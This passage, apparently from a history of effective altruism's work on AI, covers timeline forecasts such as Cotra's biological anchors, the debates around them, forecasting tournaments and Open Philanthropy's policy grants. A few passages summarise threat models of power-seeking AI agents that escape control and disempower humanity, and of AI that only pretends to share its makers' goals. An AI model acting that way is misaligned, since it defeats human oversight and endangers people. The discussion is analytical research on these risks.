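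She then projected three trends. Better algorithms would reduce the computation needed, as the table shows. The amount of computation a dollar bought, which she estimated at 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, would double about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, and eventually $1 trillion or more as the economy grew and AI became a bigger part of it. Transformative AI would probably arrive around when the cost of training it fell to what AI companies could spend.

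### One anchor worked through

Under the medium-horizon anchor, training a transformative model with 2020 methods would take 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, this would have cost $300,000 trillion in 2020, far more than all the wealth in the world.

By 2040 the requirement has halved ten times, to about a thousandth of its original value, or 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is as low as Cotra thought it would go. The amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled eight times, to 256 times the original amount. Training costs about $1.2 trillion, and from this point only cheaper hardware can lower the price. A company with $1 trillion to spend could afford it in about 2041, and one with $100 billion in about 2049.

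Replacing the medium horizon with the short one moves the trillion-dollar date from 2041 to about 2029. If the medium horizon is right but a dollar bought ten times as much computation in 2020 as Cotra thought, the date is about four years earlier than 2041. These calculations use only her central values. Her model used a wide range for the computation required, so it produced a probability for each year instead of a single date.

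The result was about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median arrival date of about 2050. Karnofsky's summary gave slightly later estimates: a more than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

Karnofsky thought the biological anchors method was the best available, though less trustworthy than climate modelling, which many experts had worked on for decades. Its dates might be too early, because besides buying enough computation, researchers have to find a way for a model to practise something like scientific research a huge number of times, and that might be prohibitively difficult. The dates might also be too late, because people could find much cheaper methods than brute-force training, or earn enough from weaker AI to pay for larger models sooner. Karnofsky thought the dates were more likely to be too late than too early. In a later post, *"Biological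 anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful.

Other people put their own numbers into the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who called the report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines, changed each value he disagreed with in the spreadsheet and recalls getting a median of about 2030. Another reworking, *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, gave 2036. The model made it much easier to see why two people disagreed. But if reasonable changes can move the median by 20 years, Cotra's date of 2050 depended heavily on her own judgement.

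### Yudkowsky's attack and Cotra's revision

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. According to Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Yudkowsky did not believe the anchors showed how much computation AGI would need. He also expected someone to discover a new way of building AI, much as people learned to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920, and thought no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent such a discovery.

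Yudkowsky had a reason to expect AGI before 2050. Even if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s to produce it, researchers would have decades to look for a better method, and they would probably find one. He later summed up his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know", adding that if she insisted on hearing the direction of her error, her timelines were too long.

His objection to the anchors is serious. A brain and a computer program may do the same job so differently that we can learn little about one from the computation the other uses. One defender of the report, a researcher who had worked at Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley, replied in the LessWrong thread and called the method "the worst form of timelines prediction, except all those other approaches". He said that comparisons between natural and man-made things had worked tolerably well in the few cases where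 people knew the answer, but admitted that the evidence for this was an eight-page document.

In summer 2022, Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI ten years earlier, to about 2040. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she also raised the probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

Her main reason was that AI might transform the world before it could do almost everything a remote worker does. Automating most AI research might be enough. If human researchers would need another ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made their field ten times faster would cut that to one. Part of the change in her forecast therefore came from lowering her bar for transformative AI. But the change was also substantive, because she expected AI that could do AI research to lead quickly to AI that could do the rest of a remote worker's job.

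Automating AI research also seemed to need less training. Cotra had thought that a transformative model would have to learn difficult new skills quickly, which would take long training horizons to teach. She had seen little evidence since 2020 that this could be done with little computation. But a model that only had to write and test code could learn from short tasks and the enormous amount of code already online. She therefore gave more weight to short horizons and added an anchor for a language model like GPT-3 scaled up to roughly the size of a brain.

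Other changes also moved her estimate earlier. She had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. She had extended past trends in spending and research without allowing for the investment that profitable AI would attract or the help that AI could give researchers. Deep learning had also kept improving, on some tests faster than forecasters expected.

Cotra worried about bias in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier work look unreasonable, which gave her a motive to change her mind too slowly. But most of her friends already believed in short timelines, and many of them had built careers on the danger of AI. She constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, although almost everyone outside her circle would have said the opposite. So the report's critics, even if right, were a poor sample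 of informed opinion.

Alexander's retrospective found that Cotra's largest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress, to which she had given little attention. Her projections of spending and hardware prices were close to what happened, but she had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and Epoch AI's data showed a rise of about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, she expected the effective computation available for training to grow by a factor of 3.6 each year, when it grew by a factor of 10.7.

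Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to 2 to 3.5 years because she reasoned that researchers could aim directly at a simple test, but had no way to measure their progress towards a transformative model. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already made the obvious improvements. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

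Alexander concluded that Yudkowsky had been right to expect earlier dates, but that the new way of building AI had not appeared. Progress had come mostly from more computation and better algorithms, as Cotra assumed. This suggests that Cotra's method was sounder than Yudkowsky allowed, although the estimate it produced was less accurate than its defenders thought at the time. Barnett, by contrast, still thought in December 2025 that a median of around 2050 was reasonable for software that could make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year, and his own median was 2045.

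Yudkowsky never published a comparable forecast. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, though he said at the time that the bet was not very serious. In December 2022 he wrote on Twitter that parents conceiving a child then "may have a fair chance" of seeing it reach kindergarten. A commenter in the LessWrong thread took these remarks to imply a median of 2028 to 2030 for AI that could kill everyone and run the economy by itself, and guessed that Cotra's median for such an AI would have been about 2056. By that reckoning, Yudkowsky's forecast will prove better than Cotra's if the AI arrives before 2037. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than saying many wrong things.

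### Carlsmith's estimate of the danger

Joe Carlsmith, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, had written a study of the brain's computing power that Cotra used for her anchors. In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he estimated how likely transformative AI was to end in disaster, rather than when it would arrive. He put the risk at about 5%, a figure he later raised.

Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe into stages. People would have to become able to build highly capable AI agents and have good reasons to do so. It would have to be hard to build such agents without them seeking power in unintended ways. Some of these power-seeking agents would then have to escape control and permanently disempower humanity. He estimated the probability of each stage, assuming all the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the estimates.

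Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Multiplying many probabilities below 100% soon gives a small one, even when each looks generous. Six stages give less than 5% if each has a 60% chance, 26% if each has an 80% chance, and 53% if each has a 90% chance. A forecaster who avoids extreme probabilities out of modesty will therefore report a low risk whatever the evidence.

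People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier stages have happened. If companies have already released AI agents that seek power and do enormous damage, attempts to control them have already failed, so another failure should seem more likely than it does today. The list may also leave out other routes to the same disaster.

Multiplying the probabilities is still correct if a catastrophe requires every stage and each probability takes the earlier stages into account. The same bias can also work in reverse, because someone who lists everything that must go right for humanity to survive will get a low chance of survival. Karnofsky used similar reasoning in 2012, when he objected that the Singularity Institute's scenario needed too many particular things to happen. Dividing the question into stages shows readers where they disagree with Carlsmith, but the 5% depends on his judgement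 at each stage, and small changes at several stages would together change it a lot.

### The charge against the funders

On 20 December 2025 Yudkowsky posted a broader accusation on the EA Forum and LessWrong, and invited people to refute it. He argued that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists generally, "Oxford EA particularly", had expected AGI too late and put the chance of ruin too low. He said they had reasoned badly, promoted these beliefs over saner ones and let them control funding. His examples were Cotra's median of 30 years and Carlsmith's 5%. He said Open Philanthropy's staff had told him that both reports represented the funder's outlook, and that MIRI should address those premises if it wanted money.

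Yudkowsky asked for evidence from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 that anyone who expected AGI within 30 years, or put the chance of ruin above 10%, had controlled substantial funds or received Open Philanthropy's public backing. He would not count private debate among the staff or the public forecast of 10% by 2036, which he thought had done harm. He compared the forecast to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance of sinking within the week while someone else is trying to get the passengers into lifeboats.

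MacAskill replied to the part about Oxford on 21 December, saying that Toby Ord, whom he considered a typical Oxford effective altruist, had given a median estimate of 15 years in 2017. MacAskill thought his own view at the time had been wrong and asked people not to treat it as Oxford's.

Ord replied the next day with data from 2017, when he had asked well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, not including Bostrom, to draw curves showing how likely AGI was to have arrived by each date. Nobody saw anyone else's curve while drawing their own. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value was 2034, then 17 years away, which was also Ord's own date.

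These figures come from only eight people, and Ord reported them eight years later. But six of the eight expected AGI within 18 years, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Oxford's effective altruists thought it was at least 30 years off. The exercise does not settle the rest of the accusation, because Ord's colleagues did not control Open Philanthropy's money and the exercise did not cover how dangerous they thought AGI would be. Ord's published estimate of the existential risk from AI was 10%, which Yudkowsky considered too low.

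The replies partly supported him about Open Philanthropy. The researcher who had worked in Berkeley said that if one had to attribute beliefs to the organisation in about 2020, they would be a median of 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. Open Philanthropy has denied having any institutional view on AI, and wrote in 2024 that its staff often disagreed. But the person who oversaw its AI work from 2016 to 2022, evidently Karnofsky, confirmed in the LessWrong thread that in 2021 he had given transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, which was later than Cotra's median. He said he now put the chance above 50% by about 2031.

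His view of the danger fits the accusation less well. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover "under 10% or over 90%". Another commenter thought most people working on Open Philanthropy's AI grants had considered the risk higher than Carlsmith did.

It is less clear that these beliefs determined how the money was spent. Karnofsky replied that a 10% to 50% chance of transformative AI by 2036 had been enough to justify urgent action. He said he had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. His 2016 posts support him, since they had already justified making AI a high priority on the grounds that it might arrive early.

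He also argued that following the people with the shortest timelines would have led to worse decisions in many cases. Many of them wanted more money for technical research and less for policy, and some wanted to spend money on almost anything that could absorb it. He had an obvious interest in defending his record, but people who forecast well don't necessarily choose good grants.

Yudkowsky answered that researchers learn what their funder wants to hear. He thought a funder that called the danger distant and probably not fatal would attract papers that suited that view, and that such papers did more harm than good. The Berkeley researcher remembered Open Philanthropy trying to prevent this. A staff member had refused to tell him their view on a question so that grantees would not adjust their own.

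Two other recollections in the thread support Yudkowsky. One commenter described a private talk in 2018 by people close to Open Philanthropy who took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared that word of it would draw others into building AI. Another said that Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI up to $1.5 million but chose $500,000, partly because of what a larger grant would signal. If both accounts are right, Open Philanthropy's public position was more cautious than some of its advisers' beliefs, and MIRI received less money because the funder was concerned about appearances.

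Open Philanthropy, however, expected faster progress than almost everyone else. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, expected the largest AI training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest of 2030 to cost $100 million. Cotra had projected a $1 billion training run by 2025. The superforecasters' figures were far below Open Philanthropy's own, which counts against Yudkowsky's suggestion that they might have sensed what answer the funder wanted.

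How much the dates mattered also depended on what the money could buy. In the mid-2022 post *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, a policy researcher at OpenAI argued that most useful work, such as improving risk assessments and getting competent people into government, was worth doing whether AGI was 10 or 30 years away. A commenter objected that the dates do matter for very expensive projects, because if AGI is twice as likely to arrive in the next ten years, it is worth spending twice as much on something that would help in that case.

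By this reasoning, Cotra's 2022 revision should have shifted money towards AI from causes such as preventing pandemics. She agreed that in theory it should, but said it would make no difference in practice. Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI than it was spending, but lacked enough people to find and evaluate grants.

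## How the belief spread within the movement

Karnofsky, Cotra and Carlsmith all worked for one funder, but much of the movement came to share their concern about AI. In the EA Survey, people in the movement rate how much priority each cause should get. Global health and poverty clearly ranked first in 2015, but support for work on AI rose steadily and had caught up with it by 2024, according to Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*. Of the roughly 1,850 people who answered, 35% called AI a top priority and 30% said the same of global health and poverty. When asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave an average of about 35% to longtermist causes, including global catastrophic risks, and about 37% to helping people in the near term.

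The most involved members care most about AI. Survey respondents who described themselves as highly engaged allocated 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term help for people. Less engaged respondents allocated 29.7% and 45.8%, respectively. People may come to care more about AI as they spend time in the movement, or those less concerned about AI may leave and stop answering surveys.

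There is some direct evidence that people changed their minds. In Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization*, 42% of respondents said they had switched causes since joining the movement. Of these, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and 54% (more than a fifth of all respondents) had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. That category covers more than AI, and the survey could not reach people who had left the movement.

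The number of people working full-time on AI safety also grew, from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, according to an estimate by Stephen McAleese, who counted the staff of AI safety organisations. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, grew faster, rising about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. ChatGPT came out during this period, so many of the applicants may have become interested in AI without the influence of effective altruists.

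### Four places where the belief took hold

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, had met people with these ideas for years as a graduate student at Berkeley. They were a close group on the edge of academic discussions about AI. When Sam Bankman-Fried began giving large sums to their causes in 2022, she expected their influence to grow and decided to study them. Hendrix (2024) records in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that she asked her co-authors why the work would matter if the community had dissolved a year later, but by 2024 the community was bigger than ever.

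In 2024, Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of First Monday. They argued that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They also argued that this community's recruiting and research reinforced each other.

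The team first used grants from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund to identify who did AI safety work. It then examined four sites, which Princeton CITP lists as career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The study describes what people do at each site, which can explain how the belief might have spread. It does not measure how many people changed their minds at each one, so it cannot show which site mattered most.

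Career advice gave newcomers a reason to join and directed them to jobs. In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed described how 80,000 Hours presented AI safety as important, tractable and neglected, then listed jobs in it at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. Recruits often came from computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy. Many had read the same few books, among them Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. The web forums let them discuss the subject with people who took it seriously, which some valued more than the doctrine. Ahmed met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who told her they did not agree with all the ideas but liked the community.

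Ahmed's main doubt about forecasting was how anyone could produce knowledge about something so speculative. She also noted that the community had its own polling organisations, whose statistics went to journalists and policymakers. People can easily drop a forecast's caveats when they repeat it, as Yudkowsky did when he cited the median from Cotra's biological anchors report as Open Philanthropy's outlook. In 2024, Ahmed wondered what people who expected utopia or disaster within three to five years would say once those years had passed. The first of their deadlines falls in 2027.

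In safety research, the third site, people posted papers on web forums without peer review and built on each other's work very quickly. They had practical reasons. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in frontier AI is like three years elsewhere. Researchers gave other reasons to David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, who collected them in 2023. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

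A drawback of this speed is that few people outside the group check the results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. This was a small pilot coded by one person, and its margin of error means the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten openly discussed their limitations, so the researchers were apparently willing to admit doubt, but nobody else had tested whether they had identified the right limitations.

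Much of what Ahmed describes happens in any young field. Economics students also read the same textbooks, follow their teachers' career advice and compete for prizes, which does not make economics false. Ahmed is also an open critic who calls much of the discussion hype. But her account gives a reason to ask how much the growing agreement about AI is worth as evidence. Two funders offered money to anyone who could show that the shared view was wrong.

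### Paying for a change of mind

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund published its own probabilities and offered prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed them. It said that it might be badly mistaken, and that its whole focus on AI might turn out to be misguided. For a $500,000 prize, an entry had to move the fund past one of these thresholds:

| Claim | Fund's probability | Threshold for $500,000 |
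|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | Below 10% or above 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | Below 30% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | Below 7% or above 35% |

The largest prize was for moving the first or third figure below 3% or above 75%. Because the fund had announced its probabilities in advance, it could not easily claim afterwards that it had always agreed with its critics. It also planned to have a panel of superforecasters judge entries, so that its own staff would not be the only judges. FTX collapsed in November, before the deadline, and the fund never paid the prizes.

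In March 2023, Open Philanthropy opened a contest on two of the same questions: whether AGI would arrive by 2043, and how dangerous it would be if it arrived by 2070. It offered $225,000 in total, with two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. Judges rewarded the essays they found most useful for their own thinking, and entrants no longer had to move a probability by a fixed amount.

Most of the six winners argued that AGI would come later or be less dangerous than people in the movement feared. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish shared a first prize for an argument from interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or dead soon. If investors believed that AGI was near, whether it would bring riches or extinction, they would save less and borrow more, and inflation-adjusted long-term interest rates would rise. Rates were low, so investors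 did not seem to expect AGI within 30 years. To the objection that most investors had never thought about the question, the three replied that anyone who had, and was confident of short timelines, could bet against the market and make money.

Another winner, Quintin Pope, criticized an analogy between human evolution and AI training that Yudkowsky's circle had used to predict a sudden loss of control. David Wheaton argued that an AI that only pretends to share its makers' goals has less than a 1% chance of emerging by default.

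These results count against the idea that Open Philanthropy paid only for agreement. But it is hard to tell whether the winning essays changed anyone's mind. When Open Philanthropy announced the results that September, it said the judges did not endorse every argument in the essays, and it gave no revised probabilities. Under the Future Fund's design, by contrast, a large prize would have proved that the fund had changed its mind.

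### When agreement is evidence

Agreement among many people is good evidence if they examined the question separately, but much weaker evidence if most of them took the answer from someone else. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and anyone who studies it reaches the right verdict 60% of the time. One person's endorsement raises the odds that the claim is true to 3 to 2. If ten people study it independently and all endorse it, the odds are about 58 to 1. If nine of the ten trusted the first instead of studying it, the odds are still 3 to 2, although a survey would show ten people in agreement.

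Some deference is sensible, since nobody can check everything, but effective altruists are choosy about whom they trust. In the 2024 survey, the average respondent mildly disagreed that the movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. Pedersen and Moss found that people who gave AI a high priority were more likely to disagree. Those people may have worked out their views for themselves, or they may have deferred to one another, as Karnofsky decided to do to some extent when he gave more weight to what interested effective altruists.

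For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) asked 17 AI safety experts how they pictured the future, and asked them to rely as little as possible on other people's opinions. Many gave the traditional answer that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but McLean reported more opposition to the standard views than he had expected. Seventeen people are too few to show how common dissent is, but the result suggests that the field is less united than it looks from outside.

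Shared funding could produce agreement even if every researcher is honest, because funders choose whom to support. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024, and that a small group of donors close to effective altruism also funds many of the programmes that train researchers. People in the field are often friends, housemates or partners of people at the companies and funders they might need to criticise. Transformer warns that under these conditions people may mistake groupthink for truth. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so its funding does not always prevent criticism.

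The funding argument is weaker than it was. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found that government money for the field overtook philanthropy in about 2023, and that grants had little connection to research topics. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as would be predicted from its roughly $1 million in grants. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has blamed interpretability's popularity on Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers associated with them. The paper's findings and Hendrycks's explanation could both be right, because a company can pay its own researchers to study a subject without making a grant.

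Self-selection is a harder objection to answer. People who find the argument for AI risk convincing are much more likely to choose a career in AI safety, so a poll of the field will find that most of its members are worried. But people who stayed out of the field are self-selected too. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe", and many of them presumably got that opinion from colleagues without studying the subject. A fair test needs people who did not choose the field and are willing to hear its arguments in full.

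### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, arranged something close to such a test. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on the main threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

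Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and later mixed teams in which the two groups tried to persuade each other and wrote down their reasons. The organisers paid for accurate forecasts and good arguments. Some questions looked as far ahead as 2100, too late to award prizes based on the outcome, so the organisers scored these by asking participants to predict the other forecasters' answers.

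Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope behind this design. The experts would supply knowledge and the superforecasters would supply judgement, and together they should have converged. On most of the risks they did not. These were the median probabilities at the end, with AI specialists as the experts in the first two rows and experts from all fields in the third:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
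|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| Humanity goes extinct from any cause | 1% | 6% |

After months of argument, the AI specialists still thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

Sceptics of AI risk can read this as confirmation of the criticism. The superforecasters had no careers in AI safety to protect, and they still thought extinction was very unlikely after hearing the specialists' best arguments. The experts were also a selected group, since about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The forecasters most and least worried about AI agreed closely on 45 shorter-term questions but disagreed on distant ones that nobody could soon check. The most worried also overestimated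 how worried other participants would be about the long run, as one would expect of people who mostly talk to those who share their fears.

On the other reading, the superforecasters were poorly equipped to forecast AI. They had earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions that would be settled within a year or two, and nobody has shown that the skill carries over to new technology or to events decades away. The forecast that the largest training run of 2024 would cost only $35 million came from this tournament. The superforecasters also gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. People who expect AI to improve slowly have less reason to fear it this century, so underestimating the speed of progress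 could also have lowered the superforecasters' estimate of the danger.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked 38 of the short-term questions, across all the risks, whose answers were known by mid-2025. It found that the worried and unworried groups were about equally accurate overall. This cannot settle which group is right about extinction, because both had made similar near-term forecasts. A forecaster can also be right that AI will advance quickly but wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

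The specialists' 3% therefore lacks outside confirmation from the superforecasters. But even the superforecasters' estimate of about one in 260 implies an expected 30 million deaths in a population of eight billion, enough to justify spending on AI safety if the money can reduce that number.

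## 2018 to 2022: Grants, think tanks and the FTX money

Before AGI was a political subject, Open Philanthropy began paying for people who could advise governments about it. Luke Muehlhauser used a historical example to explain the hope behind these grants in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, and some might have reached terrorists or hostile states. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded work on the problem, and one of the experts involved, Ash Carter, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter and the senators' staff stayed after the meeting to draft a bill. By 2013 the programme it created had dismantled 7,616 warheads.

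Unlike Carter, Muehlhauser did not know what he wanted Congress to do. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might make AI safer, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning that a funder can't tell whether achieving a goal would do good or harm.

He used invented numbers to show how much it matters. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20 units and the cost of each doubles to $50,000, even though the grant is still twice as likely to help as to hurt.

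Muehlhauser therefore mostly avoided funding campaigns for particular laws. He preferred research, training and advice, which might be useful whichever policies turned out to be right. Berger and Oehlsen, who later led the funder, wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that it gave grantees a lot of freedom and often supported people who disagreed with one another.

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) drew on earlier research to argue that experts are most likely to persuade governments when the issue is new and uncertain, when they know the decision-makers, and when officials are still working out technical questions. He expected AI to become more political and the experts' window of influence to shrink, which was also a reason to start early.

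### A think tank in Washington

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Its director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. His founding team included William Hannas, formerly a leading China analyst at the CIA, and Ben Buchanan, who studied cybersecurity and statecraft. Helen Toner joined after working at Open Philanthropy and then studying the Chinese AI industry in Beijing.

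Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the grant. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI kept improving quickly, governments would face growing demands to act, and the details of their response could matter enormously. It also thought that national security officials cared too much about staying ahead of other countries. It took this view from *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former navy secretary Richard Danzig, who argued that superior technology doesn't prevent accidents or arms races. Matheny appealed to the funder because officials trusted him and he was unusually attentive to such risks. He had also worked in global health for many years and seemed to share Open Philanthropy's interest in doing as much good as possible for the money.

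The funder also worried that it might be too early for useful advice, because nobody understood the risks of advanced AI well. Another concern was that publicity about AI and security might lead to premature regulation, as Karnofsky had feared in 2016. So much depended on Matheny that the funder would have to reconsider its support if he left.

He left for a post in the Biden White House in March 2021. Open Philanthropy had recommended another $8 million for CSET that January, and in August it added $38.9 million over three years. The Hoya's *CSET receives 42 million grant set to self fund through 2025* puts the August grant at $42 million and quotes the new director, Dewey Murdick, who called it a "huge tangible validation" of the centre's work. By then CSET had produced more than 120 reports, on subjects such as military AI and robotics patents.

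Readers could use most of that work without having any opinion about when AGI would arrive. This made CSET credible to officials who would have ignored a warning about superintelligence, but it also obscures how far the grants spread belief in AGI. Other donors also funded the work. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a $3 million grant in March 2022 for research on AI and cybersecurity. Open Philanthropy's three grants came to about $102 million, 34 times as much.

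### Oxford, London and the older think tanks

The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, grew out of Allan Dafoe's research group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It studied how governments and companies might manage very advanced AI, and trained researchers to work on the subject. Toner had been an affiliate before she joined CSET. According to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* page, by July 2022 GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy and over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn. That is about a thirtieth of what CSET received.

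Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience worked more directly with officials. Its founders, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, wrote the report *Future Proof* (2021) with Toby Ord. They urged the British government to hire more people with technical knowledge of AI and to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. The second proposal addressed a danger Muehlhauser had also described, that quite limited AI systems could contribute to an accidental nuclear war.

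Open Philanthropy also gave money to institutions that had advised Washington for years. At the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), it supported Danzig from 2017 and Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, from 2020. It gave CNAS $4.8 million for work on AI policy in July 2022, and Good Ventures lists a later grant of $8.3 million over three years. Although these grants could lead CNAS to pay more attention to AI, they could not turn it into an EA organisation, because it had many other donors and a reputation of its own.

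Matheny became head of the RAND Corporation, a much older and larger research institute, in July 2022. Open Philanthropy had funded one RAND project in 2020, and now it gave Matheny money to spend as he saw fit. One grant was for $2.5 million, part of it for training in technology policy. Another was for $5 million, and a third, made after July 2024, gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. In effect, Open Philanthropy was backing Matheny's judgement at a second institution, and RAND soon had a part in the 2023 executive order.

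### How much went to policy

By 2023, Open Philanthropy had given about $330 million to reduce risks from AI, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives a similar total of $336 million, or 12% of the funder's grants for all causes. CSET alone received almost a third of the $330 million, so policy work was a large part of the programme well before ChatGPT.

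Annual totals vary widely because the funder records the full amount of a multi-year grant in the year of the award. It recorded the $30 million for OpenAI in 2017, the $55 million for CSET in 2019, and another $47 million for CSET in 2021. One analysis, *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants*, found that annual giving rose by about $9 million a year from 2015 to 2021, but that this trend explained only about 40% of the variation.

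The 2022 AI grants in Good Ventures' *Grants Database* total about $74 million. Roughly $11 million of this, or 15%, went to work that was clearly about policy, at places such as CNAS, Rethink Priorities and the Wilson Center, which trains congressional staff. The share rises to a third with the $13.3 million for research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on trends in AI. Muehlhauser had counted an earlier grant to the same university as governance work, so the higher figure is closer to how the funder saw it.

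His list of grants from 2015 to 2020 shows that the policy programme took off in 2020. Of the 22 grants that went almost entirely to AI governance, 14 date from that year. Most were small, and the recipients included WestExec, a consulting firm that Michèle Flournoy had co-founded after leaving a senior post at the Pentagon. She and her colleagues wrote about how hard it is to test military AI well enough to trust it. Their work gave a funder worried about accidents a way to raise the subject with defence officials in terms they already used.

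### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced limits on exports to China. Companies would need a licence to sell Chinese buyers the most powerful AI chips or the equipment for making advanced chips, and Americans would need one to help Chinese factories produce such chips. Researchers at CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded, had worked on this subject for years, so the rule is a good test of what that funding had achieved.

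Two of those researchers, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, had proposed in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands jointly restrict sales of the most advanced chipmaking equipment. Companies in those three countries made nearly all of it. The restrictions were meant to make China keep buying its best chips from democracies. Those governments could then refuse to supply particular users, such as the Chinese military.

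Like this plan, the rule focused on equipment, but it cut off the best AI chips for almost all Chinese buyers, not just dangerous ones. The United States also departed from the plan by acting alone at first. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to similar limits only in early 2023.

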